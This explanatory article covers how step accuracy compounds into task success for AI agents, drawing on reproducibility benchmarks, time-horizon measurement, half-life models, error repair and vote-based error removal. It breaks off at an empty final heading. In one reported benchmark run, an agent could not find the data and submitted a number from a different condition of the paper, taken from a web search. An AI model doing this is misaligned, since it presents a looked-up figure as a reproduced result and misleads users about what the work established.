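# How progress on individual components becomes end-to-end success in multi-step AI tasks

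## Components, steps, tasks and scores

Many of the tasks people now give to artificial intelligence (AI) systems require a long series of different actions, and the result is useful only if the whole series succeeds. A system that fixes a bug in a program or repeats a scientist's calculation has to read, plan, operate software, catch its own mistakes and deliver an answer. Such a system is usually an agent, which is a language model with access to tools such as a command line or a web browser. It works in a loop, taking an action, receiving the outcome and then taking the next action.

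Progress on the parts of a task can look quite different from progress on the whole. Agents may improve for years at reading, planning and writing code yet finish almost none of the tasks that need all three, then finish most of them after one further improvement. This matters to engineers deciding which part to work on, and to governments that may have to prepare for an ability before it arrives.

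### Repeating a published analysis

An AI agent might be asked to repeat the data analysis behind a scientific paper, using the original code and data. It has to find the right files, run the code, fix any errors that stop the code from running, and report the result. Researchers call this computational reproducibility, which AI as Normal Technology's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* defines as reproducing a paper's findings when the code and data are available. Alizadeh points out that a rerun can fail even with the code and data, because the authors did not document software dependencies, because package versions or operating systems no longer match, or because the analysis involves chance.

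In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark around this work, with a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring rule. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark's hardest level and ran current agents on the resulting 39 tasks. The best agents now solve nearly all of them, so the benchmark no longer shows what agents cannot do, but its logs are still useful for studying how runs succeed or fail.

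In one task, the paper's code runs a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, and the agent must report a number for the classifier's quality. When GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, ran the paper's script, the script crashed because it had started 16 parallel processes and the working folder's path was longer than the 108 bytes the operating system allows for connections between them. The agent traced the crash to that limit, turned off parallel processing, reran the script and reported the right number. In another run with the same model, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. The agent left the links as they were, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experimental condition. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, diagnosed the connection problem in its own run, made the same repair and computed the right number,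 but the 45-minute limit ran out before the test software collected the answer.

### Components and steps

A **component** is a distinct ability or part that a task needs. Diagnosing a crash, reading a figure and finding a file in an untidy folder are all components of reproduction. A **step** is one action or decision in the sequence that makes up the task, such as the command that switched off the parallel processes. Many steps may need the same component, since every crash requires the ability to diagnose errors.

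**Step accuracy** is the probability that the agent does a single step correctly. It depends on the situation in which the agent takes the step as well as on the component behind it. In the logs that Nadgir and colleagues examined, agents sometimes took their answer from a rendered figure. These runs passed 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly first, but 47% of the time when the agent turned to a figure after abandoning the original code. The percentages describe final answers, and difficult papers are more likely to force an agent into a fallback, so the ability to read a figure may have been the same in both situations.

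Evaluators can also test a component by itself. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Easy* describes the easiest level of the benchmark, where the agent receives the code's output and only has to answer questions about it by looking through terminal text, files and figures. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, the data and the README, a short file of notes, and must produce the output itself before answering. An agent that scores well on the easy level and badly on the hard one can read results but has trouble producing them.

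The **bottleneck** is the component whose low success rate most reduces success on the whole task. Sorting failed runs by cause can help identify it. Nadgir and colleagues did this for 56 failed runs and found 18 in which the agent computed or reported the wrong quantity, 14 in which it used up its time on one failed fix after another, and 6 in which it could not install software the code needed. Fourteen of the 18 wrong quantities came from runs with one piece of surrounding software, CORE-Agent, and all 6 installation failures came from runs with another, OpenCode.

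### The model and its harness

The **harness** is the software around a model that gives it its tools, memory and working loop. Many papers call it a "scaffold". The model produces text, including commands, and the harness executes those commands, returns their output to the model and determines what the model can access. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses, though people often refer to them as if they were models.

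The harness can make a large difference. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 39 reproduction tasks in Codex CLI and 20 in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues trace part of the gap to how agents in each harness handled broken code. Agents made a targeted fix to the original code 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent. Otherwise, they tended to rewrite the analysis from scratch. Across all harnesses, targeted fixes succeeded in 95% of cases and rewrites in 68%. CORE-Agent was not worse for every model, though. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in it and 36 in Claude Code, a gap small enough to be chance.

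An agent's tools can determine whether it succeeds at a task. *ClaroAI-Bench*, a test on biomedical papers, reports that an agent with only a command-line tool reproduced none of the papers, while Claude Code with all its tools reproduced 20 of 33. Saying that "the model cannot do this task" is therefore incomplete without specifying the harness.

### Scoring a step, a task and a benchmark

Evaluators can measure success at the level of the step, the task or the whole benchmark. **Step accuracy** measures success on individual steps. **End-to-end success** is completion of the whole task without outside help. The **benchmark average** is the mean score over all the tasks in a test set, and it is the figure that news reports usually cite. The same agent can do well on one measure and poorly on another. In the simplest case, the success probabilities of successive steps multiply, so an agent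 with high step accuracy may still fail most long tasks.

Results also depend heavily on what counts as success. **All-or-nothing scoring** credits a task only when the agent completes all of it. **Partial credit** rewards the steps or milestones the agent reached, even if it did not finish. Under the benchmark's rule, the run in which Claude Opus 4.6 computed the right number but ran out of time counts as a failure, as does the run that submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

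In this invented example, an evaluator sets four milestones for each paper (files found, code run, errors repaired, result reported), and an agent attempts four papers.

| Paper | Milestones reached | All-or-nothing score | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Benchmark average | | 25% | 75% |

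If a better agent also reports the result for papers B and D, the partial-credit average rises from 75% to 87.5%, while the all-or-nothing average rises from 25% to 75%. Both rules are valid, but they serve different purposes. All-or-nothing scoring suits a scientist who needs the reported number, since a partial reproduction doesn't provide it. Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress, because a researcher learns little about improvement when most scores are zero.

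Evaluators also have to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct, and their choice affects the score. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents re-implement the analyses of 48 social science papers and compared the resulting coefficients, the estimated sizes of effects, with the original ones. For the three best agents, the coefficient had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time.

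An average score also doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the reproduction tasks whether it ran in CORE-Agent or OpenCode, but Nadgir and colleagues found that the outcome differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

### The time horizon

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because one test may be much harder than another. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as a common scale. The **time horizon** of an AI is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation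 and validity of AI time horizons*, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time, *t*. An expert's value stands in for the 29% of tasks without usable times. The agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure; where a task has a graded score, the evaluators set a pass mark at human level. Finally they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

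P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Fitting the curve gives *h* and β for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability falls around that point. For example, using natural logarithms, an agent with *h* = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 has an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task.

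METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep working, and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The typical long task in METR's sense resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, by contrast, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

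The human times are also less exact than the curve suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, recalculated the horizons to include failed human attempts, which the standard method ignores, and found that they were 28 to 47% longer. METR later added much longer tasks, measured by estimated human time, and some with a less clearly defined goal in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

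### Steady or sudden

Nobody in this debate disputes that AI systems are better at some kinds of work than at others. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of agents inside the company, the estimated rate at which agents succeeded on their own was 79% for monitoring model training, 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The disagreement is about what this unevenness means for forecasting.

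In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick argued that a single weakness can hold back an otherwise capable AI system, which then jumps forward when a laboratory fixes it. He advised watching these bottlenecks rather than benchmarks. AI companies are working on each of the weaknesses, he added, and "We won't get much warning when they break through."

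Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University draw nearly the opposite lesson in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). They set groups of agents to work on open research problems and reviewed tests that evaluators had repeated on successive generations of models. They conclude, "The trend is steady rather than sudden, so institutions can plan for it." They acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether individual abilities appear abruptly, and they advise institutions to decide in advance how to respond to specific capabilities.

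One of their examples is reproducing published analyses. They note that no agent scored above 21% on the hardest tasks of the 2024 benchmark in the first year, and that a model from late 2025 reached 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes the last part of that increase, which took days. The benchmark's maintainers had published results for Claude Opus 4.5 only a week before the article. Then Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, sent them results for the same model in a different harness. The new results were much better, especially after the maintainers corrected a few grading errors, and after three days of checking they declared the benchmark solved.

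## How step accuracy turns into task success

A benchmark score can climb quickly without any large change in the agent. The agent must complete every step to finish a task, so its chance of finishing is the product of its chances of completing each step. A small improvement in each step therefore becomes a large improvement in the chance of finishing.

### The product formula

Take a task with *n* steps. The agent does each step correctly with probability *p*, its result on one step has no effect on the others, and a single wrong step ruins the whole task. The chance of getting the first two steps right is *p* × *p*. The third step multiplies this by *p* again, and so on to the end:

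P(success) = *p*ⁿ

On a 20-step task, end-to-end success is about 12% at a step accuracy of 0.90, about 36% at 0.95, and about 82% at 0.99. Raising step accuracy by nine percentage points, from 0.90 to 0.99, therefore raises task success by about 70.

Most of the rise in task success comes when step accuracy is already high. With a step accuracy of 0.50, the agent would finish the same task about once in a million runs, and with 0.80 it would finish about 1% of them. An evaluator who credits only finished tasks would see almost no progress between those two points, even though the agent's error rate per step fell from 50% to 20%. Raising step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.99 increases end-to-end success from about 1% to 82%.

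The German team behind the V-1 missile used this formula in the Second World War for what was probably the first reliability model, according to the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998). The idea came from Eric Pieruschka, though engineers sometimes call it Lusser's law after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. In the general form, parts can differ in reliability, and the engineer multiplies the reliabilities of all of them: R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ. The formula applies to a series system, in which the failure of any part stops the whole.

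The average number of errors per task gives a quick check on such figures. If the error rate per step is ε = 1 − *p*, an agent that works through all *n* steps makes ε*n* errors on average. Its success rate, *p*ⁿ, is at most e^(−ε*n*), a bound that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives for chains of reasoning steps. An agent that averages one error per task therefore finishes at most 37% of its tasks. For example, an agent with a step accuracy of 0.95 averages one error over twenty steps, and its success rate is 36%. To finish half of its tasks, an agent must average fewer than 0.7 errors per task.

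### How long a task can the agent finish?

The same formula, turned around, gives the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen probability *s*. Set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and so:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Both logarithms are negative, so the result is positive. The table applies the formula to four levels of step accuracy.

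| Step accuracy | Error rate | Steps completed with 80% probability | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | about 2 | about 7 |
| 0.95 | 5% | about 4 | about 14 |
| 0.99 | 1% | about 22 | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | about 223 | about 693 |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% doubles the 50% length from 7 steps to 14. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the length by ten. The reason is that when *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is almost exactly −(1 − *p*), so the 50% length is approximately

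0.69 / (1 − *p*),

where 0.69 is ln(2). Task length is inversely proportional to the error rate. The approximation is slightly too high at low accuracy (6.9 steps at 0.90, where the exact value is 6.6) and very good at 0.99 (69.3 steps, where the exact value is 69.0).

A gain of one percentage point in step accuracy thus helps an agent much more when it is already accurate. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 removes a tenth of the agent's errors, which adds less than one step to the 50% length. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 removes half of its errors, which adds about 35 steps.

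### The illusion of slowing progress

This arithmetic bears on the dispute over whether training larger AI models is still worth the money. Each increase in computing power improves a model's prediction of the next piece of text by less than the one before, and scores on many tests of short questions have leveled off near the maximum, so a reasonable investor might conclude that further spending has little to offer.

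Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this conclusion does not follow. Their Proposition 1 is the task-length formula above, with the result rounded up to a whole step. It assumes that step accuracy is independent and constant throughout the task, and that the model never corrects itself, so any error means failure. They note that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text piece by piece, each depending on those before it.) People usually read the formula as LeCun did, as a warning that errors compound over a long task. Sinha and colleagues use it to argue that improvements compound too.

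Suppose the 50% length doubles at regular intervals. Setting *p*ᴴ equal to one half gives the step accuracy needed for a 50% length of *H* steps, *p* = 2^(−1/*H*). The table lists this accuracy for seven successive lengths, along with the chance of finishing a 200-step task.

| 50% length | Step accuracy needed | Gain over the row above | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 91.70% | | about 0% |
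| 16 steps | 95.76% | 4.1 points | 0.02% |
| 32 steps | 97.86% | 2.1 points | 1.3% |
| 64 steps | 98.92% | 1.1 points | 11% |
| 128 steps | 99.46% | 0.5 points | 34% |
| 256 steps | 99.73% | 0.3 points | 58% |
| 512 steps | 99.86% | 0.1 points | 76% |

Task length doubles with each row, but the gain in step accuracy shrinks by about half each time. On a benchmark of single steps, progress would seem to fade. Success on the 200-step task would show no visible change for the first two doublings, then rise fastest just when the single-step scores had almost stopped moving.

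A short test might not detect the later gains. On 500 single-step questions, a model with 99.46% accuracy would make about three errors, and a model with 99.73% accuracy would make one or two. Chance alone could produce that difference, although the second model can handle tasks twice as long.

Sinha and colleagues apply the point to METR's time horizons, which Kwa and colleagues had found to be doubling about every seven months as of early 2025. Under the formula, these horizons can grow exponentially even with diminishing returns on every individual step. Sinha and colleagues also argue that employers usually pay people for their time, so if an agent's value likewise depends on the length of the tasks it can finish, short tests understate the benefit of further investment.

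The argument shows that step accuracy scores can level off while the tasks a model can complete keep getting longer, but it gives no reason to expect the error rate to keep halving. Each halving may be harder than the last, and if step accuracy stops improving, so does task length. The benefit also depends on having long tasks to do. A move from 99.46% to 99.73% is a small gain for a customer who only wants short questions answered, and Sinha and colleagues accept that returns do diminish at the level of the step.

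### A half-life measured in human time

Steps are an awkward unit because they have no natural size. One evaluator may treat installing a program as a single step, and another may divide it into ten. If the probabilities of the ten steps multiply to the probability of the single step, the evaluators agree on how likely the installation is to succeed but report quite different step accuracies. Measuring tasks by human working time, as METR does for its time horizon, avoids this problem.

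The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) restated the product formula on that scale in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the **hazard rate**, the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. The simplest assumption is that this rate stays constant.

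Let the hazard rate be λ per minute of human working time, and divide a task of *t* minutes into *n* short, equal pieces. The agent fails on each piece with probability λ*t*/*n*, so by the product formula it completes them all with probability (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, this approaches e^(−λ*t*), which depends on the task's total length but not on how it is divided. One 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks in a row, and a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks all have the same chance of success.

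Radioactive atoms decay according to the same curve, and the agent likewise has a half-life. Its chance of success halves with every additional ln(2)/λ minutes of task. That interval is the agent's 50% time horizon, written here as T₅₀, and the formula becomes:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work just by taking it one day at a time. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's part and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

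Under the model, the horizon at any other success rate *s* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(*s*)/ln(0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The last column of the table shows how many times an agent's horizon must double before the agent reaches the higher success rate on tasks as long as its current 50% horizon.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the model | Doublings needed |
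|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes | 1.6 |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes | 2.7 |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds | 9.4 |

A user who can tolerate failure half the time, perhaps because the results are easy to check, could give this agent an hour's work, but one who needs 99% reliability could give it less than a minute's. Ord estimated that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, the 99% horizon about four years after, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after. Faster doubling would shorten these delays proportionally.

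METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The model predicts about a third, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curves and others worse, and did about as well overall, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison and said the evidence was only suggestive.

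The two curves predict similar success rates for tasks near the agent's horizon, but differ for much shorter or longer ones. For the agent with a one-hour horizon in the earlier example, the half-life model gives 87% on the 12-minute task and 3% on the five-hour one, while the logistic curve gives 80% and 20%. The choice of curve therefore matters to anyone who needs very high reliability or wants to know how often an agent will succeed far beyond its horizon. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepted new evidence that the hazard rate falls during a task, which probably makes the 99% horizon even shorter than one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

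Part of Ord's argument does not depend on a constant hazard rate. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for the 50% horizon (212 days) as for the 80% horizon (213 days). If an improvement divides the hazard rate by some factor at every point of a task, it stretches the whole success curve, and therefore every horizon, by that factor. Ord points out that the reverse also holds, so horizons at every success rate can grow by the same factor only if the hazard rate falls by that factor throughout the task. To the extent that the two doubling times match, then, newer agents have become less likely to fail at every stage of a task.

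Human professionals did not follow the half-life curve. In METR's data they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would reduce that to about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also offers a less interesting explanation, that the figures pool people of different ability. If half of a group has a half-life of one hour and the other half has a half-life of four hours, their combined success rate is about 28% on four-hour tasks and 13% on eight-hour tasks. A single half-life that fit the four-hour result would predict only 8% at eight hours. The combined rate falls more slowly because the stronger members account for most of the successes on long tasks. Pooling easy and hard tasks can have the same effect on an agent's curve.

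### Equal steps, independence and no repair

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call *p*ⁿ "only a baseline" and set beside it a more general formula:

P(success) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

Here λ₁ is the chance of a fatal failure at step 1, λ₂ is the chance of one at step 2 for runs that survived step 1, and so on. This formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for any task that ends when a fatal failure occurs. It simplifies to *p*ⁿ, with *p* measured on single steps, only if every step is equally likely to succeed, the steps are independent, and errors are not repaired.

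The assumption that all steps are equally difficult is the easiest of these to relax. If steps differ in difficulty but remain independent, their success probabilities still multiply, as the reliabilities of unequal parts do in Lusser's law. But the evaluator can no longer describe the whole task with a single value of *p*, because one weak component can make the entire product low.

The assumption that errors are independent matters far more. For 20 steps at a step accuracy of 0.95, the formula gives an end-to-end success rate of 36%. With the same step accuracy, the success rate would be 95% if 5% of runs went wrong at every step and the rest at none, and zero if every run contained exactly one error. Predicting task success from tests of single steps therefore also requires some information about how errors are distributed across runs.

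GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, which suggests that real errors cluster in particular tasks. If every task of that length carried the same 50% risk of failure, the agent would succeed in all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them. Much of the apparent randomness in the average must therefore come from differences between tasks, so an agent's half-life predicts results on a large batch of tasks better than on any one of them.

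Current agents can repair their errors, so the product formula's assumption that they never do is false. GPT-5.4 diagnosed and fixed the script crash in its reproduction task, but under the formula that crash would have ended the attempt. Repair raises the real success rate above *p*ⁿ. Sinha and colleagues also found that in some models an early mistake makes later ones more likely, which pushes the rate below *p*ⁿ.

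This objection applies less to the half-life model than to the step formula. Ord estimates the hazard rate from whether agents finished their tasks, so the rate reflects only the errors they did not recover from. Accuracy measured on isolated steps is also lowered by errors the agent would have noticed and fixed soon after.

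## When errors cluster, spread or get repaired

The product formula assumes that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, nobody can calculate end-to-end success from step accuracies alone, but the accuracies still limit it. If step 1 succeeds in a share *p*₁ of all runs, step 2 in a share *p*₂, and so on, then:

P(success) ≤ the smallest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ

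P(success) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1), or zero if this is negative

The upper limit holds because no run can succeed if the weakest step fails. An agent reaches it when its errors cluster so tightly that every failed run fails at that step. The lower limit applies when errors are so spread out that no two fall in the same run, so each one ruins a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

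| Task | Lower limit | Product formula | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 20 steps at 0.99 | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 19 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 | 41% | 50% | 60% |

When errors are rare or one weak step causes most failures, the limits are closer together, so the product formula can't be as far off.

The accuracies in these limits have to come from complete runs in which the agent attempts every step. Testing steps in isolation may give different values, because an agent partway through a task works from a record of everything it has done so far, including its mistakes.

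### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues measured how that record affects accuracy. They gave language models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

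Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of the seven models in the main test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant step accuracy of 0.99 would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the record or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha's team replaced the model's earlier answers with invented histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the team named self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because language models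 are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, large models with more than 200 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the researchers added mistakes to it. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which write out intermediate work before they answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. The result comes from one family of models on one artificial task, but it suggests that self-conditioning comes from particular training methods and can be avoided in long tasks.

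The effect of self-conditioning also depends on the task. If a single wrong step ruins the task, self-conditioning doesn't change the success rate, which depends only on how accurate the agent is when all its earlier steps were correct. Self-conditioning lowers end-to-end success on tasks where the agent could still have recovered from its first error. It also lowers partial-credit scores, because an agent that goes wrong early then earns less for the remaining steps.

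Similar failures occur in less artificial settings. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated how many involved an agent repeating or building on an earlier mistake. The share was about 20% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. They caution that judging individual steps is subjective. An agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better action.

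Accumulated error is only one cause of failure on long tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks step by step in four domains and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. Their seven causes of failure included mistakes carried over from earlier steps, but as tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint from the instructions, came to dominate. An AI judge assigned the causes, and its labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 40 runs. If this finding is right, long tasks not only give a model more chances to make mistakes but also rely more heavily on components that short tasks barely test.

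### Repairing errors

Suppose an agent catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do lasting damage. A step then ends well either because the agent got it right the first time or because it repaired the error, so the effective step accuracy is:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

With a step accuracy of 0.95 and 80% of errors repaired, the effective accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. Success on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%.

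| Share of errors repaired | Effective step accuracy | Success on a 20-step task | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 36% | about 14 |
| 50% | 0.975 | 60% | about 27 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 82% | about 69 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | 95% | about 277 |

If an agent repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, its effective error rate is multiplied by 1 − *r*, so its 50% length grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *r*). An agent that repairs 80% of its errors can handle tasks about five times as long as it could without repair.

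Error recovery is a component like reading or planning, but it improves every step at once. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with an accuracy of 95%, and reading a screen matters for only four of them. Raising the accuracy of those four to 99% increases success on the whole task from 36% to 42%. If better error recovery raises the accuracy of all 20 steps to 99%, success increases to 82%. A developer who improves error recovery could therefore see scores rise on many tasks they never worked on.

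The formula leaves out the harm that checking can do. An agent that reviews its work will sometimes change a correct step into a wrong one. If it does this to 1% of its correct steps, success in the example drops from 82% to 67%. If it does this to more than about 4%, the agent would do better without checking. Even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit because correct steps greatly outnumber errors.

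This helps explain why asking a model to check itself often helps little. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running sum before each new turn, Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recalculation. Google's Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text used up the space available for the record, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Deleting older turns from the record worked better. This suits a running sum because the agent needs only the latest total, but it would be dangerous in a task where an early instruction still matters at the end.

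An agent can repair errors more easily when it receives information from outside itself. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without such information. In the reproduction task described earlier, GPT-5.4 could fix the crashed script partly because the crash produced an error message. The agent that reported a number from the wrong experiment received no message. The share of errors an agent can repair thus depends on the task as well as the agent, and a value of *r* measured on programs with automatic tests may be much too high for work where mistakes trigger no warning.

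### A million steps without an error

Another way to remove errors is to do each step several times and compare the answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks. The team attempted 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

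MAKER used a separate language model call for every move. Each call received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. Because no call received the rest of the history, the input did not grow with each move, and mistakes in that history could not influence new answers.

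For each move, MAKER kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes. Call this lead *v*. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵛ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results.

| Required lead | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of a perfect 20-disk solution |
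|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Increasing the lead by one vote reduces the error rate about a hundredfold, so the lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The cost of a task therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

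The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning. It was accurate enough that a lead of three votes should give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting only removes errors that differ from one attempt to the next. If the model tends to give the same wrong answer to a question, more voting makes that answer more likely to win. With a 40% chance of the right answer and a 60% chance of one wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead picks the right answer only 23% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Meyerson and colleagues found repeated errors of this kind, which were much more frequent than average on a few moves. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The team reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the units of text a model produces). Answers above roughly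 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter ones.

Shared errors may also explain why majority voting barely helped in the running-sum experiment. All the votes on a turn came from a model given the same long history, including the same mistakes. In MAKER, by contrast, each call received only a single position, which earlier votes had already settled.

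The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers knew the right strategy and supplied it, the position of the disks gives the next call all the information it needs, and correct answers are always identical, so votes are easy to count. Repairing a scientist's analysis code has none of these advantages. Nobody can list the steps beforehand, a good decision may depend on something the agent read an hour earlier, and two correct repairs may look quite different. Voting on larger chunks of work doesn't solve the problem, because two attempts at a long chunk seldom match exactly, and the number of attempts needed to reach agreement grows exponentially with the chunk's length.

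Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which important problems people can divide this finely. They have tested a version of their method that divides up the task on its own, but only in preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers. Their result shows that a high end-to-end success rate doesn't require a highly capable model when the steps are easy to isolate and compare. It is weaker evidence about tasks where finding the steps is the hard part.

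Dividing work among agents can also introduce errors. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a Google Research study of 180 arrangements of one or more agents. On financial analysis, where agents can work in parallel, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning test with strictly ordered steps, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. The study also measured how strongly one agent's mistake carried through to the final result. Agents working separately with no checks amplified errors 17.2 times, and a coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. MAKER's task was also strictly ordered, but its calls exchanged only complete positions that had already been checked.

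### The hazard-rate dispute

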